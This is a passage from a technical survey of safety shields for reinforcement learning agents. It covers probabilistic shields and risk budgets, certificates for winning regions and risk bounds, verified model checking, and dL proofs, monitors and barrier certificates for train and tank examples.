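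It still fails on the coin-toss example. "Go" in $s_1$ adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, exactly the amount available, and so does "go" in $s_2$. The shield allows both because the sum only includes risks on the path the agent took. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it is sound only in the weak sense that, at every point, some safe policy could have made the choices so far.

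The pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent had behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere off the observed path. With $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ for the highest possible risks, it permits a choice only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_{k+1})\big) \;\ge\; V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu.$$

In the coin-toss example, the agent needs a total of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. "Go" contributes nothing, so the shield blocks it in both states. The pessimistic shield is sound, but it may block a safe policy's choice whenever the choices so far could also belong to an unsafe policy.

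A shield is saturated if it is sound and allowing any other policy would make it unsound. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows "go" in $s_1$ and blocks it in $s_2$, and another does the reverse. Shields in between let the agent go with probability at most $p$ in $s_1$ and at most $1-p$ in $s_2$, so the total risk is at most $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many, and none allows everything that the others allow. Proving that a shield is saturated therefore doesn't show that it allows the policies the designers care about.

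Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, but they can build towards one incrementally. They start with the classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, and go through a log of the agent's past choices. They permit each choice if the shield would stay sound, which they check by computing the risk of the worst policy it would then allow. The order matters because permitting one choice early can leave too little allowable risk to permit a more useful one later.

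The shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. If it grew in the middle of a run of the coin-toss example, it could add "go" in whichever of $s_1$ and $s_2$ the run reached, and the resulting shield would be sound in either case. But an agent that chooses "go" in both states would then be allowed to do so in every run, with a total risk of 1. Engineers therefore have to verify the update procedure as well as each shield in the sequence.

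### How much the shields allow in experiments

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management task and two drone-delivery maps. The table gives their results for a greedy agent, which pursues reward and disregards safety. Each entry gives the shielded agent's risk and the share of its proposed actions that the shield allowed. The additive shield is a variant of the $\delta$-shield that compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

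| Task and risk limit | Risk without shield | Classical shield | Additive $\delta$-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Corridor, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 97% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Smaller drone map, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Larger drone map, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

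A sound shield can block far more actions than it needs to. In the corridor with a limit of 0.2, the greedy agent satisfied the limit without a shield, yet the classical shield blocked 98 percent of its actions. The pessimistic shield did no better than the classical one on these tasks. On the larger drone map, the additive $\delta$-shield happened to keep the agent within the limit while allowing more actions than the shield built from a log. But on the smaller map and in power management, it blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit.

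The optimistic shield let the greedy agent reach a risk of 0.586 on the larger drone map, against a limit of 0.2. The shield's figures come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, and some probably understate the risk. In power management, the shield blocked nothing, yet the agent's reported risk is about 0.16 with it and 0.479 without it. This is probably because the simulation misses violations after step 50, while the model checker that produced the figures in the table includes them.

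Building a shield from a log takes a lot of data. Heck and colleagues used a million steps for each shield. Even with that many, the shield for an agent that acted at random on the smaller drone map was no more permissive than the classical one, perhaps because such an agent seldom repeats a history.

### Letting the agent divide the risk budget

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that its shield is both sound and optimal under a risk limit, which the theorem appears to rule out. The paper's model gives a set of possible values for each transition probability, for example because engineers estimated the probabilities from data, and the shield must work for the worst values in the set.

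The shield stores a budget $y$, the probability of a violation that it can still allow. At the start, $y$ equals the risk limit. At each step the agent submits an action $a$ together with a budget $v(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. Leaving aside randomised choices and the state of the specification automaton, the shield accepts the proposal if

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \;\le\; y,$$

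where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the possible probability distributions over next states. The average of the new budgets, calculated with the worst distribution, must not exceed the current budget. When the environment moves to a particular $s'$, the budget becomes $v(s')$.

Each $v(s')$ must also be at least $\beta(s')$, a precomputed upper bound on the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from $s'$ in the worst case. In a state where the specification has already failed, $\beta$ is 1. The shield is sound because the expected budget never rises and every violation uses up a budget of 1, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the initial budget. The shield also never deadlocks, because $\beta$ satisfies an inequality guaranteeing that every state has an action that stays within the agent's budget when each next state $s'$ is given exactly $\beta(s')$.

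In the original four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes $B$, the bad state alone uses up $0.1 \times 1$, which leaves nothing for $S_1$, so the agent has to take $A$ from then on. If it takes $A$ first, it can keep the whole 0.1 for later steps.

The coin-toss example shows why the result is compatible with the theorem. The agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it between $s_1$ and $s_2$ before the coin lands. An agent that would go only in $s_1$ assigns 1 to $s_1$ and 0 to $s_2$, which averages 0.5. An agent that would go in both needs a budget of 1 in each, which the shield rejects. The shields in the theorem receive only the history and the current choice, so they can't distinguish these two agents in $s_1$. The budget shield can, because the agent has to assign a budget to $s_2$ before the coin lands.

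So the difference arises because the agent can allocate the budget. If the designers fixed the allocation in advance, the shield would again depend only on the history and the current choice, and the theorem would apply. In the coin-toss example, assigning $p$ to $s_1$ and $1-p$ to $s_2$ gives exactly the saturated shields that Heck and colleagues describe.

"Optimal" here refers to reward rather than to minimal interference. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that for every safe policy, the shield accepts some policy that earns at least as much reward, up to a small error. The error is zero if $\beta$ is exact. Otherwise it depends on how much $\beta$ overestimates the exact values, relative to the slack between the risk limit and $\beta$ in the initial state. If $\beta$ is too high by at most 0.001 and the slack is 0.049, the error is at most 4 percent of the largest possible total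 reward. The theorem requires some slack, and the sequence of abstract states and actions must determine the sequence of real states.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shield will allow a safe agent's actions if the agent divides its budget badly. If an agent intends to go only in $s_1$ but assigns 0.5 to each state, the shield won't let it choose "go" with probability 1 in $s_1$, although its intended behaviour was safe. A learning agent therefore has to learn good allocations as well as good actions. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose the allocations with a heuristic. The shield stays sound under any heuristic whose proposals it checks, but the optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that the heuristic will find the allocation that earns the most reward.

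## Proofs and certificates for finite models

Engineers can show formally that a shield meets its specification in every environment that conforms to the model, either by proving that the synthesis algorithm is correct for every specification and model or by checking the particular shield it produced. The proof only has to be done once, but it covers the algorithm as written down, and the program that implements it may differ. Checking has to be repeated for each shield, but it works even if the synthesis program has bugs.

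### The correctness proof

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their construction is correct for pre-shields and say that the reasoning for post-shields is similar. The proof follows an arbitrary run of the shielded agent. At each step, the shield's memory holds a game state $(q, q_M)$, where $q$ is a state of the specification automaton and $q_M$ is a state of the abstraction.

1. The shield permits an action only if the next game state lies in the winning region $W$, so a run that starts in $W$ stays there.
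2. From every state in $W$, whatever the environment does next, at least one action leads back into $W$. The shield therefore never deadlocks.
3. The component $q$ is always the state that the specification automaton would reach by reading the run itself.
4. Every state in $W$ is a safe state of the game, so $q$ can be an error state only if the abstraction has already failed. In an environment that conforms to the model this never happens, and the run satisfies the specification.

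Step 1 requires the start state to be in $W$, but the published construction does not check this. The tank with the second shower has an empty winning region, yet the construction would still return a shield for it, and that shield would allow the agent no actions.

### The minimal-interference proof

Proving minimal interference requires showing that every block is justified. A blocked action may be harmless in the real environment, so Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and show that the action is dangerous there.

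In this second MDP, every observation that the abstraction allows next is equally likely. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation without leaving the abstraction. Since this is a safety specification, the violation occurs after finitely many steps. Each of these steps has a positive probability in the second MDP, so the violation does too, whatever the agent does after taking the action.

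For example, closing the valve at level 3 can empty the tank in three seconds. In the second MDP, the level is equally likely to stay or fall in each of those seconds, so an agent that closed the valve there would violate the specification with probability at least $1/8$.

Both proofs exist only on paper, where small errors are easy to miss. Alshiekh and colleagues merge the failures of the tank game into one error state, but their text identifies the failures as $F \times Q_M$, which their own definition counts as safe. Human readers will easily correct this, but a program that followed the text literally would treat every state with an intact specification as an error. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) mention a subtler error in the published pseudocode of a probabilistic verification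 algorithm. The algorithm had a soundness proof, but its pseudocode contained an omission that affects only 1 of 78 standard benchmark models.

### Checking one particular shield

The winning region can serve as a certificate for the shield built from it. Suppose a solver returns a set $W'$ and claims that the agent can stay safe from every state in it. A separate program can confirm the claim by checking three conditions:

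1. The start state is in $W'$.
2. No unsafe state is in $W'$.
3. Every state in $W'$ has an allowed action whose modelled successors are all in $W'$.

These conditions show that a safe shield exists. To check a shield that is already installed, the program also has to confirm that the shield permits at least one action in each state of $W'$, and that *every* action it permits there leads only to states in $W'$. Any run then starts in $W'$ and stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found $W'$.

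Here are three states of the water tank, checked against the winning region given earlier:

| State | Permitted action | Modelled successors | Levels inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for three seconds or more, level 4 | close | closed for one second, level 4 or 3 | 3 to 99 |
| Closed for one second, level 3 | stay closed | closed for two seconds, level 3 or 2 | 2 to 99 |
| Closed for two seconds, level 2 | stay closed | closed for three seconds or more, level 2 or 1 | 1 to 99 |

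All three pass. (In the first state the shield also permits "stay open", which leads to level 4, 5 or 6 and passes too.)

If the solver has the bug from the earlier example and stops after one backward round, its set $W'$ wrongly includes the state "closed for one second, level 2". Staying closed can lead to level 1 with one more second to wait, a state the solver removed in its first round. Opening the valve breaks the three-second rule. Neither action keeps the tank inside $W'$, so condition 3 fails, and the checker can report the state where it fails. The checker also finds the other two states that the second round should have removed, levels 96 and 97 with the valve open for one second.

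The check would also catch a typing error in the installed table. If $W$ is correct but the table permits closing at level 3, one possible successor is "closed for one second, level 2", which lies outside $W$.

With 600 combinations of level and valve setting, at most two actions in each and at most three successors per action, the check takes at most 3,600 lookups. Solving the game is also fast, so the main advantage of checking is simplicity. The checker doesn't have to compute a fixpoint, and a person can review its few lines of code.

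Passing the check doesn't establish minimal interference. The float switch from the previous section passes, even though it leaves the agent no influence over the valve. To certify that a shield isn't too strict, the solver can also record the round in which it removed each state, with unsafe states counting as round 0. The checker then confirms that, from every other removed state, each action has a possible successor removed in an earlier round, which proves that the environment can force a violation from any removed state. The checker must also confirm that the shield permits every action that is certain to stay in $W$.

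### A certificate for an upper bound on risk

Probabilistic shields need numbers instead of a set. Let $x(s)$ be a claimed upper bound on the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve from state $s$. The Bellman operator $B$ looks one step ahead and calculates what the claimed values imply for each state:

$$B(x)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

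*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) shows that the claim is true if $B(x)(s) \le x(s)$ in every state. A checker can test this inequality in one pass over the model. The lowest achievable risks are the least fixed point of $B$, and by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, the least fixed point of a monotone operator is at or below every $x$ that satisfies the inequality. The check on $W'$ uses the same theorem, but the winning region is a greatest fixed point, so it contains every set that passes conditions 2 and 3.

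The running example works as a small safety problem if its three states are called "crashed", "landed" and "flying". While flying, the agent can choose an action that leads to each state with probability $1/3$, or one that always leads to a crash. If the claimed risk while flying is 0.5, looking one step ahead under the first action gives $\tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = 0.5$, so the claim passes. A claim of 0.4 gives about 0.47, so the checker rejects it for being too low. A claim of 0.6 passes because it is a valid but looser bound.

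The precomputed bound $\beta$ in the budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is a certificate of this kind. They call it an inductive value function and require

$$\min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s') \le \beta(s)$$

in every state that isn't unsafe, with $\beta = 1$ in the unsafe ones. The extra maximum covers the worst transition probabilities that the model allows. Their soundness proof works for any $\beta$ that satisfies the inequality and starts within the risk limit, so it doesn't depend on how a solver found $\beta$.

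A bound on the lowest achievable risk is of little use for judging an agent that doesn't try to minimize risk. If the permitted actions depend only on the current state, engineers can delete the blocked actions from the model and replace the minimum in $B$ with a maximum, a case that Chatterjee and colleagues also cover. The certificate then bounds the highest risk that any agent can reach under the shield. In the four-step example from the previous section, where a shield with a limit of 0.1 permits action $B$ every time, the smallest bound that passes is 0.34 in the start state, so no valid certificate can show that the shield meets its limit.

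### Why value iteration can report too low a risk

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that compute such risks from a model. Most use value iteration, which starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others and applies $B$ repeatedly. Ignoring rounding, the values after $n$ iterations are the lowest risks of a violation *within $n$ steps*. They approach the risk over unlimited time from below.

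Programs have traditionally stopped when a round of value iteration changes the values by less than some threshold, such as $10^{-6}$. Kohlen and colleagues point out that the values can still be arbitrarily far from the true ones when this happens. Consider a machine that fails with probability $10^{-7}$ each second, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. Both endings are equally likely, so the risk of failure is 0.5. The first round changes the value from 0 to $10^{-7}$, which is less than the threshold, so the program stops and reports a risk of $10^{-7}$.

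If the program measured the change relative to the current value, it would run for about 900,000 rounds and report a risk of about 0.083, which is more accurate but still too low. With either stopping rule, a shield with a limit of 0.1 would let the agent start the machine. The certificate check rejects the first answer, $10^{-7}$, at once because looking one step ahead from it gives almost $2 \cdot 10^{-7}$.

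The problem only affects risks over unlimited time. For a violation within 15 steps, value iteration runs 15 rounds and is done.

Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration algorithm solves the problem by running a second sequence that approaches the risk from above. This sequence starts at 1 everywhere except in a safe end state, and the program stops only when the two sequences are close together. For the machine, the first round gives an interval from $10^{-7}$ to almost 1, so the program continues. It needs about 69 million rounds to narrow the interval to a width of $10^{-6}$, but the true risk lies inside the interval whenever the program stops.

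Before computing the bounds, the program merges groups of states in which an agent can stay forever. Otherwise, if a drone can keep flying back and forth between two cells, an upper bound of 1 in each cell keeps the other cell's bound at 1, and the upper sequence never falls. When the program computes the lowest risk, it can merge these states into the safe end state, because an agent that stays in the loop never causes a violation.

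Rounding can also cause errors, because computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers with limited precision. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates. One remedy is to round up when computing upper bounds and down when computing lower bounds. They also tried smoothing, which mixes each new value with the previous one so that small rounding errors are less likely to break the inequality. Exact fractions avoid rounding errors but can become very long.

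### Verifying the solver or checking its answer

Kohlen and colleagues verified the solver itself. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every logical step. They first proved that interval iteration is correct with real numbers. Then they refined the algorithm into LLVM code, a low-level language that compilers turn into machine code, and proved each refinement step correct. The code replaces real numbers with floating-point numbers rounded in the safe direction, so the computed bounds remain valid.

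With rounding, the proof no longer guarantees that the bounds converge, but they did converge on all 49 benchmark problems tested, which had between one million and 100 million states. The verified code was about as fast as the unverified versions in the same model checker, mcsta.

Chatterjee and colleagues verified a checker rather than the solver itself, also in Isabelle/HOL. They extended the model checker Storm to produce certificates, which the checker tests with exact fractions. Their two best methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 problems. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models with more than ten million states. The certificates also helped them find bugs in their code as they wrote it.

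Kohlen and colleagues acknowledge that certificates let developers improve the solver without redoing any proofs, but they worry that a checker would also need evidence that the loops were merged properly. Without it, the checker might confirm the wrong fixed point. This isn't a problem for an upper bound on risk, because the inequality $B(x) \le x$ is sufficient even in a model with loops. Lower bounds need more evidence, so Chatterjee and colleagues add a ranking function, which assigns each state a number to prove that the agent can't avoid all risk of reaching an unsafe state. A $\delta$-shield needs both kinds of bound because it compares each action with the safest one. If it overestimates the safest action's risk, it may permit actions that it should block.

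The two approaches leave different things to trust:

| Possible source of error | Verified solver | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or its code | proof rules it out | checker rejects a wrong bound |
| Rounding | proof covers it | exact fractions avoid it |
| Merging of loops | user must trust it | checker rejects a wrong bound |
| Building the MDP from the model file | user must trust it | user must trust it |
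| Reading and converting data | user must trust it | user must trust it |

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to several requirements at once, which can include goals such as eventually reaching a destination. Chatterjee and colleagues leave stochastic games, in which an opponent makes some of the choices, to future work. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) addresses one class of these games.

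### What TEMPEST computes and what its users have to trust

TEMPEST is a shield synthesis tool built on Storm. Pranger and Könighofer know of no other such tool for probabilistic environments. TEMPEST reads a model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, and outputs a lookup table. Users originally had to write their own code to load the table into their learning software, but TempestPy now does this for them.

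The tool stores the lowest achievable risk after each action, and the shield compares this risk with the user's threshold at every step, like the fixed-limit shields in the previous section. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones. The 2026 version adds sound algorithms for stochastic games, so users can model another vehicle or robot as an opponent instead of guessing how likely each of its moves is. The tool lists every state explicitly, which limits it to fairly small models.

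Total risk can build up under the resulting shield, as in the four-step example. Pranger and Könighofer's claim that the shield provably enforces the threshold whatever the environment does is therefore too strong if it refers to total risk. The shield also exceeds the threshold by design in states where no action qualifies. With a threshold of zero, the shield guarantees that no violation occurs, as long as the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid every violation.

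The published workflow uses the solver's numbers without certifying them. For risks over unlimited time in an MDP, certification would be easy to add. A separate program could take the lowest stored risk in each state as $x(s)$ and test whether $B(x) \le x$, provided the solver rounds its results up.

Even then, users would have to trust everything that happens before the solver starts. Suppose the program that reads the tank's model file drops the transitions in which the level falls. The tank can never run dry in the resulting MDP, so a certificate that the risk of running dry is zero would be valid for this MDP, and a verified checker would accept it.

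The query can also be wrong. Pranger and Könighofer define risk with a formula that, read literally, uses the lowest probability of staying safe. Their code example correctly uses the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state. A user who copied the formula instead would get a shield that favors dangerous actions, and a certificate for the computed numbers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

For grid-world tasks, the accompanying MiniGridSafe library generates the PRISM model automatically from the definition of the learning environment. This avoids the errors people make when writing the model by hand. Users then have to trust the generator, though they can inspect the code it produces, which is readable. A second tool makes it easier to catch errors in reading a model file. Storm and mcsta both accept models in the JANI format, so engineers can load the same file into both and compare the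 number of states and the computed risks. If the results differ, at least one tool has parsed the file incorrectly or miscalculated.

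## Proofs for continuous systems, neural networks and code

The water tank's shield needs only 602 game states because the model divides the level into one-litre bands and time into whole seconds. A train's position and speed are real numbers that keep changing between its controller's decisions. Nobody can list all the states of such a system, so a proof has to cover infinitely many at once.

### Why enumeration fails

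Engineers can divide the range of real values into a grid and check every cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) estimate that checking a condition on a $d$-dimensional unit cube to precision $c$ takes about $(L/c)^d$ grid points, where $L$ is a bound on how fast the checked quantities can change. If $L/c$ is 100, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

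Limits on motion make the problem worse. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield on a grid of positions may have to store the last two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration, and the last three to enforce a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A road divided into 200 cells has 40,000 possible two-position histories and 8 million three-position histories.

A coarser abstraction stores only whether each value passes a threshold, which can produce impossible commands. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an engine controller that must keep a fuel-mixture error $\mu$ below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. A shield that treats the two thresholds as unrelated true-or-false signals may require $|\mu| < 0.02$ to be true and $|\mu| < 0.2$ to be false, which no number satisfies. Wu and colleagues exclude such combinations while they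 compute the shield. This guarantees that real values can satisfy every correction, but it doesn't model how the engine will respond.

### Proving a loop invariant

Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes a controller and its physical surroundings in a single program, called a hybrid program. A hybrid program can assign a value to a variable, abort the run if a test $?Q$ fails, choose between two programs ($\alpha \cup \beta$), run two programs in sequence ($\alpha;\beta$), or repeat a program any number of times ($\alpha^*$). It can also follow differential equations for any length of time while a condition holds. The formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ holds after every run of $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ means that $P$ holds after at least one run.

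The simplest train model of Feng and colleagues has two actions, braking at rate $b$ and accelerating at rate $A$. The train has position $x$ and speed $v$, must not pass the point $e$, and gets a new command at most $T$ seconds after the last one:

$$\mathrm{Ctrl} \equiv (a := -b)\ \cup\ \Big(?\big(x + vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} \le e\big);\ a := A\Big)$$

A second program, $\mathrm{Plant}$, describes how the train moves until the next command. The train follows the equations $x' = v$ and $v' = a$ for some time $t \le T$, during which its speed can't become negative.

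In $\mathrm{Ctrl}$, the test before $a := A$ is the guard. The safety claim is $\mathrm{Init} \to [(\mathrm{Ctrl};\mathrm{Plant})^*]\,(x \le e)$. Because the loop can run any number of times, engineers prove the claim with a loop invariant $J$, a formula that satisfies three conditions:

1. $\mathrm{Init} \to J$: the invariant holds at the start.
2. $J \to [\mathrm{Ctrl};\mathrm{Plant}]\,J$: every permitted action and every resulting motion preserves it.
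3. $J \to x \le e$: it rules out a violation.

The checks here follow the same pattern as those on the set $W'$ in the previous section, but use a formula instead of a table of states. For the train, $J$ is $x + v^2/(2b) \le e$, which means the train can still stop in time if it brakes now.

Braking preserves $J$. After $t$ seconds of braking, the position is $x + vt - bt^2/2$ and the speed is $v - bt$. Substituting these into $x + v^2/(2b)$ leaves its value unchanged, because each metre travelled shortens the remaining braking distance by a metre. During acceleration this quantity rises steadily, so it is largest at $t = T$, and the guard checks its value at that time.

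These three conditions don't exclude deadlock. If a controller permits no action, it has no runs, and $[\mathrm{Ctrl};\mathrm{Plant}]\,J$ is true because there is nothing to check. Feng and colleagues therefore also require a proof of $J \to \langle\mathrm{Ctrl}\rangle\,\mathrm{true}$. The train controller satisfies this formula because braking has no guard.

### A braking example

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² or accelerate at 1 m/s². Its reaction time $T$ is one second. If it brakes at once, it needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 2) = 100$ metres to stop.

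If it accelerates first, it covers $20 + 0.5 = 20.5$ metres in that second and reaches 21 m/s. Stopping from there takes another $21^2/4 = 110.25$ metres, for a total of 130.75 metres.

| Distance left before $e$ | Invariant (100 m needed) | Guard (130.75 m needed) | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | holds | holds | braking or accelerating |
| 120 m | holds | fails | braking only |
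| 95 m | fails | fails | braking, but the train passes $e$ |

A monitor that only checked whether the train had passed $e$ would raise no alarm in any of these rows. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can stop when it detects a violation, but a physical system can't go back and try something else.

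The guard is exact in this example, because a train that fails it and accelerates for the full second can't stop in time. In general, the proof obligations establish soundness and the absence of deadlock but not minimal interference, so a controller that always brakes would also satisfy them.

Checking the obligations can reveal errors that are hard to see. Feng and colleagues also print a guard for a train whose controller may choose any acceleration $u$ between full braking and full power. If the braking response is known exactly, that guard is the one above with $u$ in place of $A$. If the train is moving at 1 m/s and the controller chooses $u = -1.5$, the train stops after two thirds of a second and 33.3 centimetres. The guard's formula gives 31.25 centimetres, because it covers the full second as if the train rolled backwards after stopping. With 32 centimetres left, the guard permits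 the action and the train passes $e$ by more than a centimetre. Condition 2 is therefore false for the printed guard, and a sound theorem prover can't accept it. The paper's train experiments use two-action controllers, which don't have this problem.

Someone still has to find the invariant. Feng and colleagues state that a program can decide all the obligations if the model has no unknown functions and its differential equations have polynomial solutions. For other models, a person may have to guide the proof in a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, which is built for dL.

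### From a proof to a monitor

The proof covers every choice that the controller permits, so a learning agent can use any method to choose among them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) used this to shield learning agents, with adaptive cruise control as the test case. The shield needs a quick way to check whether the proved controller permits the agent's choice.

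ModelPlex, a tool that works with KeYmaera X, derives this check from the controller. It starts from the formula $\langle\mathrm{Ctrl}\rangle(a = a^+)$, where $a^+$ stands for the agent's proposal. This formula is true if some run of the controller ends with that acceleration. ModelPlex then removes the program operators by a series of proved steps until only arithmetic remains. For the train, the result is

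$$a^+ = -b\ \ \lor\ \ \Big(x + vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} \le e\ \land\ a^+ = A\Big).$$

At runtime, the shield evaluates the formula with the measured position and speed. If the result is false, it uses a fallback action, here full braking. A constructive proof that the controller always has a permitted action also yields such a fallback.

ModelPlex can treat the whole loop body in the same way. The resulting model monitor checks whether the modelled controller and plant could lead from one measurement to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that, if they could, the safety proof applies to the new state.

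A violation of the model monitor is more serious than a violation of the controller monitor. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback recovers from a bad control decision, because the controller monitor catches the decision before it reaches the brakes or the motor. Their theorem about model violations assumes that the fallback acts from the last state that fitted the model, and that the plant then behaves as modelled. In a real system, the plant has already left that state by the time measurements reveal the violation.

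Suppose the train is 120 metres from $e$ at 20 m/s and its worn brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of 2. The shield applies full braking. One second later the speed is 19 m/s instead of 18, and the model monitor reports a violation. The fallback is full braking, which the train is already doing, so it stops 80 metres past $e$. After such a violation, Fulton and Platzer's agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes. That may help a car that can swerve, but the proof doesn't guarantee success.

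Engineers can put some of this uncertainty into the model. Mitsch and Platzer let a command's real effect differ from the commanded value by up to $\Delta$, and they also handle inexact sensors. With $\Delta = 0.2$ m/s², the train is guaranteed only 1.8 m/s² of braking, and its worst-case stopping distance grows from 100 to about 111 metres. The proof then covers slightly worn brakes, but it assumes the value of $\Delta$.

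### Leaving parts of the model open until runtime

A large $\Delta$ makes the shield cautious for as long as it runs, even if the brakes turn out to be good. Feng and colleagues avoid this by proving the controller safe for *every* value of the unknown quantities. Their proof treats the bounds on these quantities as parameters, which a separate program fills in at runtime.

In the train example described earlier, a commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$. If $\theta$ is known to be at least $\underline\theta$ and $\varphi$ at most $\bar\varphi$, the train can brake at a rate of at least $\underline\theta b - \bar\varphi$, which replaces $b$ in the invariant. Tightening the bounds must never make the invariant harder to satisfy, because otherwise learning more about the train could turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

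The bounds come from noisy measurements. Suppose $\theta$ is known to be 1, the true $\varphi$ is 0, and the noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The designers accept a probability of $10^{-6}$ that a bound is wrong, which requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations. Averaging $n$ measurements divides the margin by $\sqrt{n}$. If the errors happen to average zero, the shield's estimates develop as follows:

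| What the shield knows | Upper bound on $\varphi$ | Braking it can count on | Stopping distance from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a prior limit of 1 m/s² | 1 | 1 m/s² | 200 m |
| One measurement | 0.475 | 1.525 m/s² | 131 m |
| Average of 25 measurements | 0.095 | 1.905 m/s² | 105 m |

If an unknown varies from place to place, as the slope of the track does, the shield needs an extra assumption about how fast it can change. If the slope's effect changes by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre, a measurement taken 100 metres back can still bound the effect at the current position, but the shield must add 0.1 m/s² to the bound. The closest measurement needs the smallest addition, but averaging over many measurements reduces noise, so the best way to combine them depends on the track and the sensor.

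A learned policy can choose the mixture and how much of a total risk budget to assign to each new bound, because any choice is sound under two restrictions. The policy must choose before it sees the measured values, because an agent that took 25 readings and kept the most favourable one would get a bound that is wrong far more often than the calculation allows. The shield also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because the agent's intervening actions may have depended on it. When the budget runs out, the bounds stay as they are and the proof still holds.

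In a compatible environment, the probability of any violation stays within the budget. Feng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated set-ups. Agents without a shield crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, and agents with the adaptive shield never crashed. The same shield without runtime measurements also prevented every crash, but agents using it earned less reward. In one task, where a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge in the dark, the average return was 4.2 with measurements and −5.0 without them.

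A few thousand episodes can't confirm a risk limit of $10^{-7}$ per episode, so the evidence for the limit is the proof. The limit also adds up over episodes. A train that learns for 400,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps goes through at least 4,000 episodes, so the guaranteed limit on the risk over the whole training is 0.0004 or higher.

### Reachability analysis

Finding a loop invariant takes human insight, some of which reachability analysis replaces with computation. For a proposed action, a program computes a region $R$ that contains every state the system could reach within a given period. The shield permits the action if $R$ contains no unsafe state and a proved fallback can take over from every state the system could be in when the period ends. Without the second condition, the check covers only that period. Feng and colleagues note that most methods that run online give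 only such bounded guarantees.

Programs can rarely compute the exact set of reachable states, so they compute a larger set that contains it and has a simpler shape. This is sound, but the shield blocks safe actions when only the extra states fail the check.

When the train brakes from 20 m/s, it covers 19 metres in the first second while its speed falls to 18 m/s. A program that uses boxes stores this as a position between 0 and 19 metres and a speed between 18 and 20 m/s. The box includes a state that the train never reaches, 19 metres ahead and still at 20 m/s, from which it would need another 100 metres to stop. A shield that requires enough braking distance for every state in the box must therefore allow 119 metres, although 100 are enough. If each box covers only a tenth of a second, the figure drops to about 102 metres, but the program needs ten times as many boxes.

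### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety over unlimited time without computing where the system goes. It is a function $h$ that assigns a number to each state. For a system with state $s$, motion $\dot s = f(s) + g(s)u$ and control $u$, Henzinger and colleagues give three conditions:

- $h(s) \ge 0$ in every initial state.
- $h(s) < 0$ in every unsafe state.
- $\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s) + g(s)u\big) + \alpha(h(s)) \ge 0$ wherever $h(s) \ge 0$.

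Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first term of the last condition is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition allows $h to decrease far from the boundary but not where $h = 0$, so the system can't cross into the states where $h$ is negative.

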